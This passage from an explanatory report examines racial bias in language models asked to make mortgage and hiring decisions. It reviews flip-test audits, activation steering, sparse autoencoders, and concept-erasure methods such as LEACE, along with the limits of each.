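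A language model can therefore treat applicants differently by race even if it was never trained on a lender's files. Cook and Kazinnik tested five models from 2024 whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model 197 simulated mortgage applications in two versions, identical except that one described the applicant as Black and the other as white. All five recommended higher average interest rates for the Black applicants, by 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points.

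The economists then replaced the applicant's race with a college, either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, where less than 1% of students are Black. The average gaps were in the same direction but smaller, from 0.01 to 0.16 points. These gaps could partly reflect the colleges' reputations or religion, since Brigham Young is a Mormon university.

### How far lenders use these models

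Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that lenders do not normally let a language model decide on loans. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, agree and add that these models usually predict credit risk less well than established methods on tabular data. Language models are more useful for extracting information from documents, and a lender could then feed that information into a conventional model. A summary or a risk warning written by a language model could still carry bias into a decision that someone else makes.

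Estimates of how common AI is in the mortgage industry vary widely. *Mortgage industry AI adoption lags financial services sector* (Kingsley, 2026) reports on a survey of companies that account for about 40% of US mortgage lending. Nearly 95% used AI somewhere, and the average company had it in production for about 10 of 38 possible uses. But *Mortgage lenders slow to deploy AI, despite being a priority* (McNamara, 2026) reports that only 17% of lenders had AI in production, while more than 80% were evaluating it. The surveys may have counted different things. Both cover AI in general, so neither shows how many lenders use language models in underwriting.

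Mortgage brokers, who help borrowers find a lender but don't approve loans, have adopted chatbots faster. MPA's *The Intelligence Advantage* describes a 2026 survey of more than 250 brokers, in which about four fifths of those using AI used general chatbots such as ChatGPT. About a quarter used AI products for underwriting or checking income.

Most mortgage companies get AI as part of other companies' software rather than building language models, according to National Mortgage Professional's *The Mortgage Industry Needs Practical AI Governance, Not Just AI Ambition*. ICE Mortgage Technology, a large software vendor, promises in *The AI native mortgage* that its AI will not make final decisions on approvals or prices. The Mortgage Bankers Association, the main trade group, has published a legal analysis that recommends assigning a human loan officer to every mortgage, National Mortgage News'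 *Wither AI* reports. Experiments in which a language model approves or denies loans by itself therefore test what could happen rather than describe ordinary practice.

### The same application in two neighborhoods

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues' *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) is the largest such experiment with real applications. They took applications that lenders had denied from the 2023 HMDA data, all from areas in five states with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. For each, they made a second version set in a mostly White area with a similar average income in the same metropolitan region. They kept the applicant's income, loan amount, debts and loan-to-value ratio the same. They gave the resulting 8,373 pairs to four small open models.

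Three of the four models denied the minority-area versions more often. The largest gap, 20.6 points before rounding, was for applications from Hispanic areas in New York, where Meta's Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the minority-area versions and 34.0% of the others. The fourth, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap.

The researchers also tried adding instructions against bias. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points, across 15 combinations of state and minority group.

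| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Obey fair lending law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighborhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as a fair lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Telling the models to ignore the neighborhood halved the gap for one of them but made little difference to the two others with a clear gap. No instruction worked for every model. The experiment may not be a fair test of instructions, because every prompt used a single format, different from the one the developers used in training, which can affect how closely a model follows instructions.

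When a model denied an application, it also had to choose reasons from the nine standard codes that lenders report. Agarwal and colleagues compared these reasons for pairs in which the model had denied both versions. Mistral seemed fair judging by its decisions alone, but in New York it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic-area versions and 2.56 for the White-area versions. It cited "other" in 51.3% of the first group and 7.7% of the second. These percentages come from fewer than 80 pairs, but Mistral cited "other" significantly more often for minority areas in 11 of the 15 combinations.

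Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama trained further for financial work, gave credit history as a reason more often for applications from minority areas, although the applications contained no credit history. The models also did not seem to be repeating the original lenders' reasons. Their reason codes overlapped little with the lenders', and for three of the models the overlap was slightly smaller for the minority-area version of the application, which was the version the lender had seen.

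A model's stated reasons are also generated text, so they may not describe how it reached its decision. They still matter to applicants because Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for a denial, and an applicant who is told "other" doesn't know what to fix or dispute. An audit that compared only approval rates would have missed this problem in Mistral.

The decision gaps are limited evidence about hidden proxies because the prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, so the models didn't have to infer anything from an address. The experiment is closer to changing a protected attribute than to testing a subtle proxy for one, and a careful lender would leave that percentage out. The area's relative income also differed slightly between the two versions, which could account for a small part of the gap.

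The applications had no credit scores either, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that the models may have relied more on the neighborhood because they had little other information. Cook and Kazinnik offer mixed evidence on this. When they added other financial details to a test that had included only a credit score and the applicant's race, the average gap in interest rates shrank for three of their models but grew for two.

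### Activations and directions

These experiments examine only the model's inputs and outputs. With an open model, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes in between. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token, and the next layer adds its own results to those numbers. The activation for the last token of an application matters most for the decision, because the model uses it to choose the first word of its answer. That activation can contain information from everything earlier in the text, including the applicant's name.

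An activation in a large model has thousands of numbers, and usually no single number represents only race or only income. Researchers can look for information about race by comparing the activations for two nearly identical texts. Suppose an activation had just three numbers. At some layer, an application with a name common among White Americans gives (2.0, 1.0, 4.0), and the same application with a name common among Black Americans gives (2.5, 0.8, 4.1). Subtracting the first activation from the second gives (0.5, −0.2, 0.1).

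For a single pair, that difference could be due to anything about the two names, such as their length. Averaging over many pairs removes most of these accidents and leaves what the names in each set have in common:

direction = average of (activation with Black-associated name − activation with White-associated name)

The result may still include more than race, since names can also suggest someone's age or social class.

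Finding a direction shows that the activations contain information about race. It doesn't show that the model uses this information. To test that, researchers can add a multiple of the direction to an activation and let the model continue from there, which is known as steering:

steered activation = original activation + strength × direction

With a strength of 10, the activation for the White-associated name becomes (2.0, 1.0, 4.0) + 10 × (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) = (7.0, −1.0, 5.0). If the model now denies an application it had approved, the later layers respond to this direction. A negative strength moves the activation in the opposite direction.

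Cook and Kazinnik built a direction in the model's activations from pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white," and later used such directions to reduce the gaps in interest rates. They also measured how closely each token's activations aligned with the direction in texts that mentioned a college but not race. The alignment was strongest at the college's name and weak elsewhere. This is better evidence than the interest rate gap that the model connects these colleges with race, because the direction came only from words for race.

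### Equal decisions, different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England applied these methods to Gemma-3-12B, a model whose decisions seemed fair. They invented 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a White-associated name and the other a Black-associated name, each taken from a list of 15. They allowed the model only two answers, one for approval and one for denial.

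Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed in only 22 of the 1,500 pairs, with just the White-associated name approved in 12 and just the Black-associated name in 10. With so few disagreements, a true gap of more than about 1 percentage point is unlikely for applications like these. Gemma did respond to what it read, since it approved more people as credit scores rose above about 600.

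Two other models of similar size, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also treated the two sets of names alike. But in Agarwal and colleagues' audit, Llama-3.1-8B denied minority-area applications 12 percentage points more often, so a model that passes a flip test on names can still fail one on neighborhoods. Llama-3.1-8B may have reacted more strongly in the audit because a stated percentage is a plainer signal than a name, or because the audit's applications had no credit scores.

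Gemma's activations differed between the two sets of names. The length of the average difference was near zero in the first layer, grew to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, and fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying a signal of race and then suppressing it just before it answers.

"Amplifying" may be too strong a word for part of this growth. Activations tend to get longer as each layer adds to them, and the difference was about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew roughly in proportion to the activations. Still, it didn't fade, as it might have if the model had discarded the information from the name.

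### Reversing decisions by steering

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann steered Gemma on 100 of the pairs. The model had approved 32 of the applications with White-associated names. The researchers added the average difference to the activations for these 32, one layer at a time, at strengths up to 40. In layers 18 to 24, the highest strength turned nearly all of the approvals into denials. Steering had little effect in the early layers or in the late layers, where the difference was largest.

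The difference in the late layers might have been a by-product of other calculations, with no bearing on the decision. Tripathy and Buckmann tested this by taking the difference from late layers and adding it at layer 24 instead. When they added the difference from layer 46, a strength of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They conclude that the late layers still carry information about race that could affect the decision, but that the model has learned not to use it there.

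This is reasonable evidence that the late difference is more than noise. The difference from layer 46 is longer than the one from layer 24, so multiplying each by 10 gives a larger push with the one from layer 46. The lower strength therefore doesn't show that the signal is more powerful in the late layers.

The effect was also mostly one-way. Steering approved applications with Black-associated names toward the White-associated ones changed far fewer decisions than steering the other way. Steering in either direction also turned few denials into approvals. That could be because Gemma denied about two thirds of the applications, and many of them may have been far from approval. But this can't explain why the two groups of approved applications responded so differently.

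The pattern was reversed in Qwen, where steering changed the most decisions for Black-associated names and worked in the later layers instead of the middle ones. The hidden difference is therefore hard to interpret as a general association between Black applicants and higher risk, because then a push toward Black-associated names should have caused the most denials in both models. Llama gave no reliable result. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model put less than half of its probability on the two permitted answers, which suggests that steering had made its output incoherent.

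### How much strong steering can prove

The Llama result raises the general objection that a strong enough intervention may put a model into a state that no real application would produce, where its answers may be poor evidence of how it normally works. The models had to choose between approval and denial, so even a badly disrupted one would still give a decision.

This is a serious concern for Gemma because the average difference was about 1% of the size of an activation, so a strength of 40 adds something about 40% as large as the activation. Changing the name on an application moves the activation along this direction by only as much as a strength of 1, on average. The original test of 1,500 pairs changed names in this way, and fewer than 2% of the decisions changed.

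Tripathy and Buckmann's main answer is a placebo test. They calculated new differences from pairs of White-associated names and pairs of Black-associated names. Steering with these reversed far fewer approvals, so the original result doesn't come simply from changing names.

But the same-race differences were also much smaller, as one would expect when little distinguishes the groups of names being averaged, so multiplying them by 40 gave a smaller push. Tripathy and Buckmann report no test in which they first scaled the differences to equal length. The placebo therefore shows that Gemma separates names by race more than it separates names within a race, but it doesn't show whether any push of the same size would have reversed the decisions.

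The one-way effect is a better answer to the objection. Pushing toward White-associated names uses the same difference with the opposite sign, so the push is equally large, but it changed far fewer approvals. The size of the push alone can't explain that gap. Gemma may still break down more easily in one direction than in the other, and steering with random directions of the same length would help to rule this out.

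Gemma's activations have proxy capacity, because they reveal which set of names an application came from. But at the strength names normally produce, this information had almost no influence on decisions, so an auditor applying Datta and colleagues' definition would probably not find proxy use. A model that reads text can hardly avoid representing what a name suggests, and the same information may help it with harmless tasks.

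Tripathy and Buckmann nevertheless argue that regulators should require tests of a model's internal activations as well as its decisions. They also showed that they could make the hidden signal affect Gemma's decisions again, so a fair result on one audit doesn't guarantee that a model will stay fair. This result supports their proposal more strongly than the steering results alone. It is less clear whether their findings apply to the models lenders are likely to use. Cook and Kazinnik expect banks to prefer open models that they can run on their own computers, to protect customers' data, while Agarwal and colleagues think banks are more likely to use larger and proprietary models. Outside researchers can't examine the activations of most proprietary models.

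### Why sparse autoencoders found no race feature

A direction calculated from pairs of names can reveal only a difference that researchers already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find meaningful directions without being told what they are. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum:

activation ≈ f₁ × direction 1 + f₂ × direction 2 + f₃ × direction 3 + …

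There can be many thousands of directions, but training pushes most of the f values to zero for any one activation. Each f is called a feature. Researchers label a feature based on the texts that make it active, using labels such as "mortgages" or "low credit scores." If one feature were active mainly for Black-associated names, an auditor could check how it affected decisions, much as they would for a column in a table.

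The method can detect a concept that researchers add by steering. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, gave a small Gemma model a sentence about a visit to a theater. None of the active features in the last layer related to food. After the researchers steered the model toward the concept of food, about 15% of the active features did, according to labels assigned by another AI model.

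Tripathy and Buckmann looked for race in the same way, using sparse autoencoders that Google released for Gemma-3. At four layers, they measured how strongly each feature was associated with the race suggested by the name, after controlling for the financial details and the county. They found no race-related meaning in the features with the strongest associations.

They offer two explanations. Information about race may be spread over many features, each changing only a little. This would resemble the invented lender's ten-feature model, in which no single weight looked important but together the weights restored most of the officers' penalty. Alternatively, the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small, and a larger one might have a separate feature for race.

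The size of the signal may also matter. Gao and colleagues altered the model's activations at every layer until a classifier was 99.9% certain that the concept of food was present, whereas changing a name altered Gemma's activations by only about 1% on average. A sparse autoencoder reproduces activations only approximately, so it could leave out a difference that small. To help separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the search with larger autoencoders and check how much of the difference between the two sets of names each one preserves.

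## Removing information about race from large models, and the limits

A lender can tell a language model to ignore race, or it can edit the activations that carry information about race. Giving an instruction takes almost no effort and no special access, while editing requires access to the activations.

### Instructions not to discriminate

Instructions against bias work well in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models 111 real resumes from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four such instructions. Averaged over the four, the gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less for every open model they tested.

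They then made the task more realistic by adding an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Racial gaps appeared or widened even though the instructions stayed in the prompt. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11, and three commercial models from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest average gap was 12 points, and it reached 15 with some individual instructions.

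These gaps favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men, the opposite of the bias in most of the lending examples. To test whether the employers' praise for diversity was the cause, Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases from Meta's description, but the gaps stayed about the same size. For a lender, basing a decision on race is disparate treatment whichever group gains.

Other small changes to the prompt changed the gap. It disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For 63 resumes, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but it never mentioned either in its reasoning.

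Smaller models can respond even more erratically to instructions not to discriminate. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) invented college applicants and job candidates whose names suggested one of four racial groups. They measured bias with a score that is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if every profile is accepted for two groups and rejected for the other two. Google's Gemma 2B scored 13.5 on admissions. Telling it not to discriminate raised the score to 19.6, and adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised it to 23.1. A sentence rejecting affirmative action lowered the score to 0, but only because Gemma then accepted no one. Llama 3.2 3B accepted nearly everyone when told not to discriminate. An auditor who checked only the bias score would count both results as successes.

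These scores show how much one sentence can change, but not how biased the models usually are, because Nguyen and Tan chose prompts that produced a visible bias. Cook and Kazinnik found a similar effect in lending when they told a Mistral model the race of the loan officer it was playing. When the prompt gave only a credit score and the applicant's race, the "white" officer charged Black applicants 0.31 percentage points more than white ones, and the "Black" officer charged them 0.37 points less. When the prompt included full financial details, both officers charged Black applicants more, by 0.14 and 0.07 points respectively.

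Agarwal and colleagues also found no instruction that worked for every model in their mortgage tests. A lender might still find one that works for its own model and prompt, but it would have to test again after changing either.

### Deleting a direction

Concept erasure edits a model's activations so that a particular kind of classifier can no longer use them to predict a chosen attribute, such as an applicant's race. The simplest method deletes the direction along which the groups differ.

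In the earlier three-number example, an application's activation was (2.0, 1.0, 4.0) with a White-associated name and (2.5, 0.8, 4.1) with a Black-associated one, so the direction was (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). To find how much of this direction an activation contains, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the results and divide by the direction's squared length, 0.30:

White-associated name: (1.0 − 0.2 + 0.4) / 0.30 = 4

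Black-associated name: (1.25 − 0.16 + 0.41) / 0.30 = 5

Subtracting 4 times the direction from the first activation and 5 times the direction from the second gives (0, 1.8, 3.6) in both cases. This activation is now the same for both names, so the next layer cannot use it to distinguish them.

Real activations also differ for many other reasons, so deleting one direction doesn't make them identical. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows what deletion can guarantee against linear readers, which multiply each number in an activation by a weight and add up the results. It proves that no linear reader can predict the group with a lower average error than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every group. This holds for any of a broad family of error measures.

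One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear reader's average score for a group equals its score for that group's average activation. If the groups have the same average activation, they get the same average score, and nonzero weights don't improve the reader's predictions. The other half shows that if the averages differ at all, some linear reader can use the difference to improve its predictions.

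LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and their numbers are uncorrelated.
2. Delete the direction in which the groups' averages differ. For two groups there is only one.
3. Undo the rescaling.

Belrose and colleagues erase an attribute from a whole model one layer at a time, starting with the first and fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits have changed. Fitting the edits separately could leave some of the attribute behind, because an edit at one layer changes what the later layers compute.

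### What linear readers miss

Equal averages do not mean that the information is gone. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the applicants fall on four points in equal numbers:

| Group | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| B | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The two groups' averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying the two numbers reveals the group every time, because the product is 1 for A and −1 for B. A neural network can also separate the groups by computing max(0, x + y) + max(0, −x − y), which is 2 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B. As in the example with houses and condominiums, neither feature reveals anything by itself, but the two together do.

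Tests on photographs show that this happens with real activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the activations of four image models for a large set of celebrity faces, using 85 pairs of labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones." On the data used to fit the erasure, a linear reader had an AUC of exactly 0.5 for the erased label, as the theorem guarantees. On new faces, linear readers reached about 0.54 to 0.55, and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

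The later layers of a language model are nonlinear too, so they could in principle recover race in the same way. Belrose and colleagues cite evidence that networks mostly store concepts linearly, and suggest that linear erasure may therefore be enough in practice. It is enough for lending only if the later layers don't use any information about race that remains, and the only way to find out is to test the model's decisions.

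### Moving everyone to the midpoint

Deleting a direction can disrupt a model. In the three-number example, ordinary applications contained 4 or 5 times the direction, and deletion left them with none, an amount that the later layers may never have encountered. Affine concept editing moves every activation to the middle instead:

edited activation = activation − (amount − midpoint) × direction

The amount is how much of the direction the activation contains, and the midpoint is halfway between the two groups' averages. Here the midpoint is 4.5, so both activations become (2.25, 0.9, 4.05). This makes them as indistinguishable as deletion does, but keeps them close to their original values.

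Karvonen and Marks used this method on four open models. They calculated directions for race and gender from short invented scenarios, not from the resumes. Before using a direction, they divided each of its numbers by how much that number normally varies, so that the most variable numbers did not dominate. They applied the edit to every token at every layer. Nobody needs to know a candidate's race to use the edited model, and every candidate's activations go through the same formula.

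In the realistic hiring tests, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. Where a model had shown no bias to begin with, its average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. The loss in general ability varied more. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
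| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Simple deletion worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral in early trials, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Gemma-3 models have unusually large activations, which may make them more sensitive to edits.

This is the most encouraging result for any method of editing activations, because directions found using one kind of text also worked on another. But it concerns hiring, not lending, and covers only two racial groups. A general-knowledge exam is also weak evidence of whether an edited model could still tell a risky borrower from a safe one.

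### Control vectors on simulated loans

Cook and Kazinnik tested a related method on their 197 simulated mortgage applications. They steered the model along a direction called a control vector, tried strengths from −0.2 to 0.2, and kept the one that gave Black and white applicants the most similar interest rates.

The table shows the average difference in interest rates between the two versions of an application, regardless of which was charged more, for prompts with full financial details. The figures are in hundredths of a percentage point.

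| Model | Race stated: before | After | Race implied by college: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 17.4 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 | 16.2 | 7.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Across all prompts, including those that gave only a credit score, the gap shrank by 33% on average and by about 70% at best. The method worked better when the prompt stated the applicant's race. Among prompts with full financial details, the gap shrank by an average of 45% when they stated race, but by only 22% in the case more realistic for a lender, where the model had to infer race from the applicant's college.

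Even these reductions are probably overstated, because Cook and Kazinnik chose each strength using the same applications on which they measured the result. Some differences remained in every case. When Mistral's prompt included only a credit score and a college, the average gap fell by almost half, but the number of applications with different rates rose from 58 to 72.

The design also has a legal problem. Cook and Kazinnik steered only one group's applications, either the Black versions or the white ones, until they matched the other group's unsteered versions. A lender that did this would need to know each applicant's race and would process applications differently because of it, which looks like disparate treatment even if it makes the rates equal. Affine concept editing avoids this particular problem because it applies the same formula to everyone.

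Another option is to steer a model only when its activations suggest it will give a stereotyped answer. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, trained a linear detector to recognize such activations, and steered six models only when it found them. On a test with questions such as which of two people forgot a meeting, where the right answer is often that there isn't enough information, Llama 3 8B's bias score fell from 13.6 to 1.5. But both the detector and the steering direction came from that same set of questions. On a different test, which checks how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an alternative, every model improved by less than 1.5 points.

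A lender would also struggle to train the detector. A reader can recognize a stereotyped answer to one of these questions by itself, but can't tell from a single denied loan whether the applicant's race played a part.

### Averaging over race inside the model

Nguyen and Tan looked for a larger part of the activation that carries race. They copied part of one applicant's activation into another's and checked whether the model then made the decision it would have made if the second applicant had the first one's name. They used training to adjust which part to copy until this worked as often as possible. At the best layers of Gemma 2B, copying that part produced the expected decision about 85% of the time.

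This part is a subspace, a set of many directions taken together. Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all racial groups and left the rest of the activation unchanged. This resembles Pope and Sydnor's repair for small models, except that the averaging happens inside the network. The method reduced Gemma's bias score by 58% for admissions and 38% for hiring. It reduced Llama's bias by 32% for admissions but did not work for hiring.

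Deleting the subspace cut Gemma's bias even further for admissions, by 81%. In hiring, it made Gemma reject everyone.

### Removing features that a person can read

All of these methods require researchers to know in advance which attribute to remove. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried a method that doesn't. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the data couldn't show whether the classifier should learn profession or gender. A lender faces a similar problem when flood risk and prejudice both lower approvals in the same neighborhood.

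Researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, into features, then estimated how much each feature affected a profession classifier's answers, which produced a list of 67. A person looked at the texts that activated each of these features most strongly and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as features for language associated with women. The researchers set those 55 to zero.

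They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| | Answers that match profession | Answers that match gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| After removal and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time. The result is strong, and it depends on a person's judgment of what is relevant. A fair lending reviewer makes the same kind of judgment when checking the columns of a small model.

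But Pythia-70M has less than a hundredth as many weights as Gemma-3-12B. The method can remove only features that a person can recognize, and Tripathy and Buckmann found no recognizable race feature in Gemma-3. The autoencoders for Pythia also did not reproduce 1% to 15% of the variation in its activations, and information about an attribute could remain in that part.

### Information spread over many directions

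Nguyen and Tan got their best results with a subspace of 500 directions in Gemma 2B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, and 1,000 directions in Llama, whose activations have 3,072. Karvonen and Marks removed most of the bias using a single direction for race at each layer.

The location of the edits may be part of the explanation. Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token at one layer, so later layers could still get information from the applicant's name. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer. Nguyen and Tan also point out that disrupting a model's use of race takes less than controlling it completely. Editing a single direction could therefore be enough to equalize decisions, while other directions still reveal an applicant's group.

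The figure of 500 is the number of directions that worked best in one procedure, not a count of the directions that carry race, and some of the 500 probably carry other information. Deleting 500 random directions made Gemma reject every applicant, so a lender can't keep deleting more of the activation to be safe.

Small models can have the same problem, as in the ten-feature example, but an auditor can list their features and calculate what those features reveal together.

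### Legitimate details that reveal race

Even a perfect edit to the directions for race leaves everything else in the application. He and colleagues separate two ways of learning a hidden attribute. One is to infer it from information that the model is supposed to use. The other is to read something extra from the activation. If the permitted information is a yes-or-no fact, the best AUC anyone can achieve from it alone is

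0.5 + (difference between the groups in how often the fact is true) / 2

In the two-neighborhood example, that gives 0.5 + 0.6 / 2 = 0.80 for anyone who knows where an applicant lives. Erasure cannot lower this figure as long as the model needs the neighborhood to estimate flood risk. The same limit applies to small models.

An activation can also be statistically independent of group and still help reveal it. If an activation in the four-point example contained only the first number, a later layer that got the second number from elsewhere in the application could compute the group exactly.

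It is less clear how much this matters for real decisions. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from resumes and added membership in an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from a mostly White university nearby (Georgetown or Emory). The models again favored the Black-associated candidates. The edit had been built from other signals of race, but it reduced these gaps to below 2.5 points as well. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but removing a direction for race probably would not remove a preference based on prestige. The models therefore seem to use some of the same directions for indirect signals, such as colleges, as they do for names, but they might not do so for a signal spread over income, debts and county.

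### Useful information lost with race

Erasing race completely can conflict with judging risk. Suppose an activation has one number for group and another that is 1 for living in South, and flood risk properly costs residents of South 5 points. LEACE removes the number for group. It also has to equalize the groups' averages for the other number, which are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. It does this by raising everyone in A by 0.3 and lowering everyone in B by 0.3:

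| Applicant | Number for South before | After | Points lost for flood risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in South | 1 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| B, in South | 1 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| A, in North | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| B, in North | 0 | −0.3 | −1.5 |

The erasure has removed a legitimate 3-point gap between the groups, so the average deduction is now 2.5 points for each. But two neighbors with the same flood risk now get scores that unfairly differ by 3 points because they belong to different groups.

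He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If the attribute is associated with the outcome a model is supposed to predict, linear erasure must either destroy the linear information about that outcome or leave the attribute partly detectable among people with the same outcome. They measured the effect on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. LEACE lowered the AUC of a linear model for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. The AUC of a small neural network fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897, because the network could recover information that linear models could not.

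A proposed version of LEACE removes only the differences between people with the same diagnosis. It kept the linear model's AUC at 0.865 and, among patients with the same diagnosis, hid whether they had a chest tube about as well as standard LEACE did. The equivalent in the lending example is to erase information about group separately within each neighborhood, which would leave the 5-point deduction for flood risk the same for everyone.

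The result then depends heavily on what the lender holds constant. If it removed information about group among applicants with the same repayment record, it would preserve group differences in repayment. If it held its officers' past decisions constant instead, the method would by design preserve the link between group and those decisions, including the part that came from prejudice. The same choice arises with small models, where the penalty on disparity, for instance, shrank the effects of flood risk and prejudice together.

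Removing bias from a large model can also damage abilities that seem unrelated. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, searched Llama-7B for neurons, individual units inside its layers, that contributed to predictions such as "The nurse is a woman." Some of these neurons also supported many other abilities. Switching off just two lowered the model's accuracy on reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5% and on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. They reduced gender bias without this damage by choosing neurons more selectively, but tests for bias alone would not have revealed the difference.

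### New prompts

An edit that works on one prompt may fail on another. Nguyen and Tan found a race subspace using college applications written as sentences, then applied it to applications written as bulleted lists. Averaging over race then cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, averaging over race reduced the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8, but replacing the entire activation with an average reduced it almost as much, to 5.1.

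In their one apparent success, deleting the subspace from admissions reduced Gemma's bias in hiring by 63%. Deleting a random subspace of the same size reduced it by 46%, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with race.

With these failures in mind, Karvonen and Marks took their directions from one set of texts and tested them on another, and their edit worked on the new texts. They used larger models, edited more of the network and moved activations less, and any of these could explain why the edit carried over. All of their tests were about hiring, so a lender would need to check the edit on loan applications in its own format.

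A small model doesn't have this weakness in the same form, because its columns mean the same thing every time. But its repair can still become outdated if the applicants change, for example if members of B start moving to North.

### Further training

Training a model after an edit can bring bias back. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and had a classifier use those activations to predict people's professions from their biographies. They measured how much more often the classifier correctly identified a profession for one gender than for the other, combined over all professions. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased activations, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the reduction.

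LEACE's guarantee still held, because it covers only the averages for all women and all men. Within one profession, the refitted classifier could still find differences between women and men. Something similar happened in a small model when the invented lender deleted one of its ten features and retrained.

Further training doesn't always have this effect. In the experiment with professors and nurses, it made the classifier slightly less dependent on gender, even though gender perfectly matched profession in the training data. The removed features stayed at zero, and the remaining ones apparently gave the classifier a better way to predict profession.

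Training a language model on loan officers' decisions pushes it to use any signal of race that remains after erasure. Very little training may be needed. Tripathy and Buckmann made Gemma-3 consistently biased by adjusting fewer than 6,000 numbers in one layer. They set out to create bias and had not erased anything first, so their result shows how easily training can bring race into a model's decisions but doesn't show how long an edit would last. Keeping an edit in place during training might help, but Belrose and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model would then learn to store the attribute in a nonlinear form.

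### Why no test can prove that race is gone

An auditor can prove that an activation reveals race by building a reader that recovers it. If the reader fails, another might succeed.

After LEACE, the chest X-ray activations passed two common checks but still contained information about chest tubes beyond what the diagnosis gives. In the first check, a linear reader did no better than chance on the data used to fit the erasure. The theorem guarantees that result, so it was no evidence about new patients. In the second, a stronger reader predicted chest tubes with an AUC of 0.804, lower than the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone, which seemed to show that the activations added nothing. But when He and colleagues gave the reader the diagnosis and compared only patients with the same diagnosis, the AUC was 0.771, far above chance.

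A lender should therefore test whether linear and nonlinear classifiers can predict race from the model's activations among applicants with the same finances. Adding nonlinear classifiers would catch more, but the test would still cover only the classifiers the lender tried. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, nobody can protect an attribute against every possible nonlinear classifier and keep the rest of the activation intact. In the worst case, finding the attribute could be as hard as breaking encryption.

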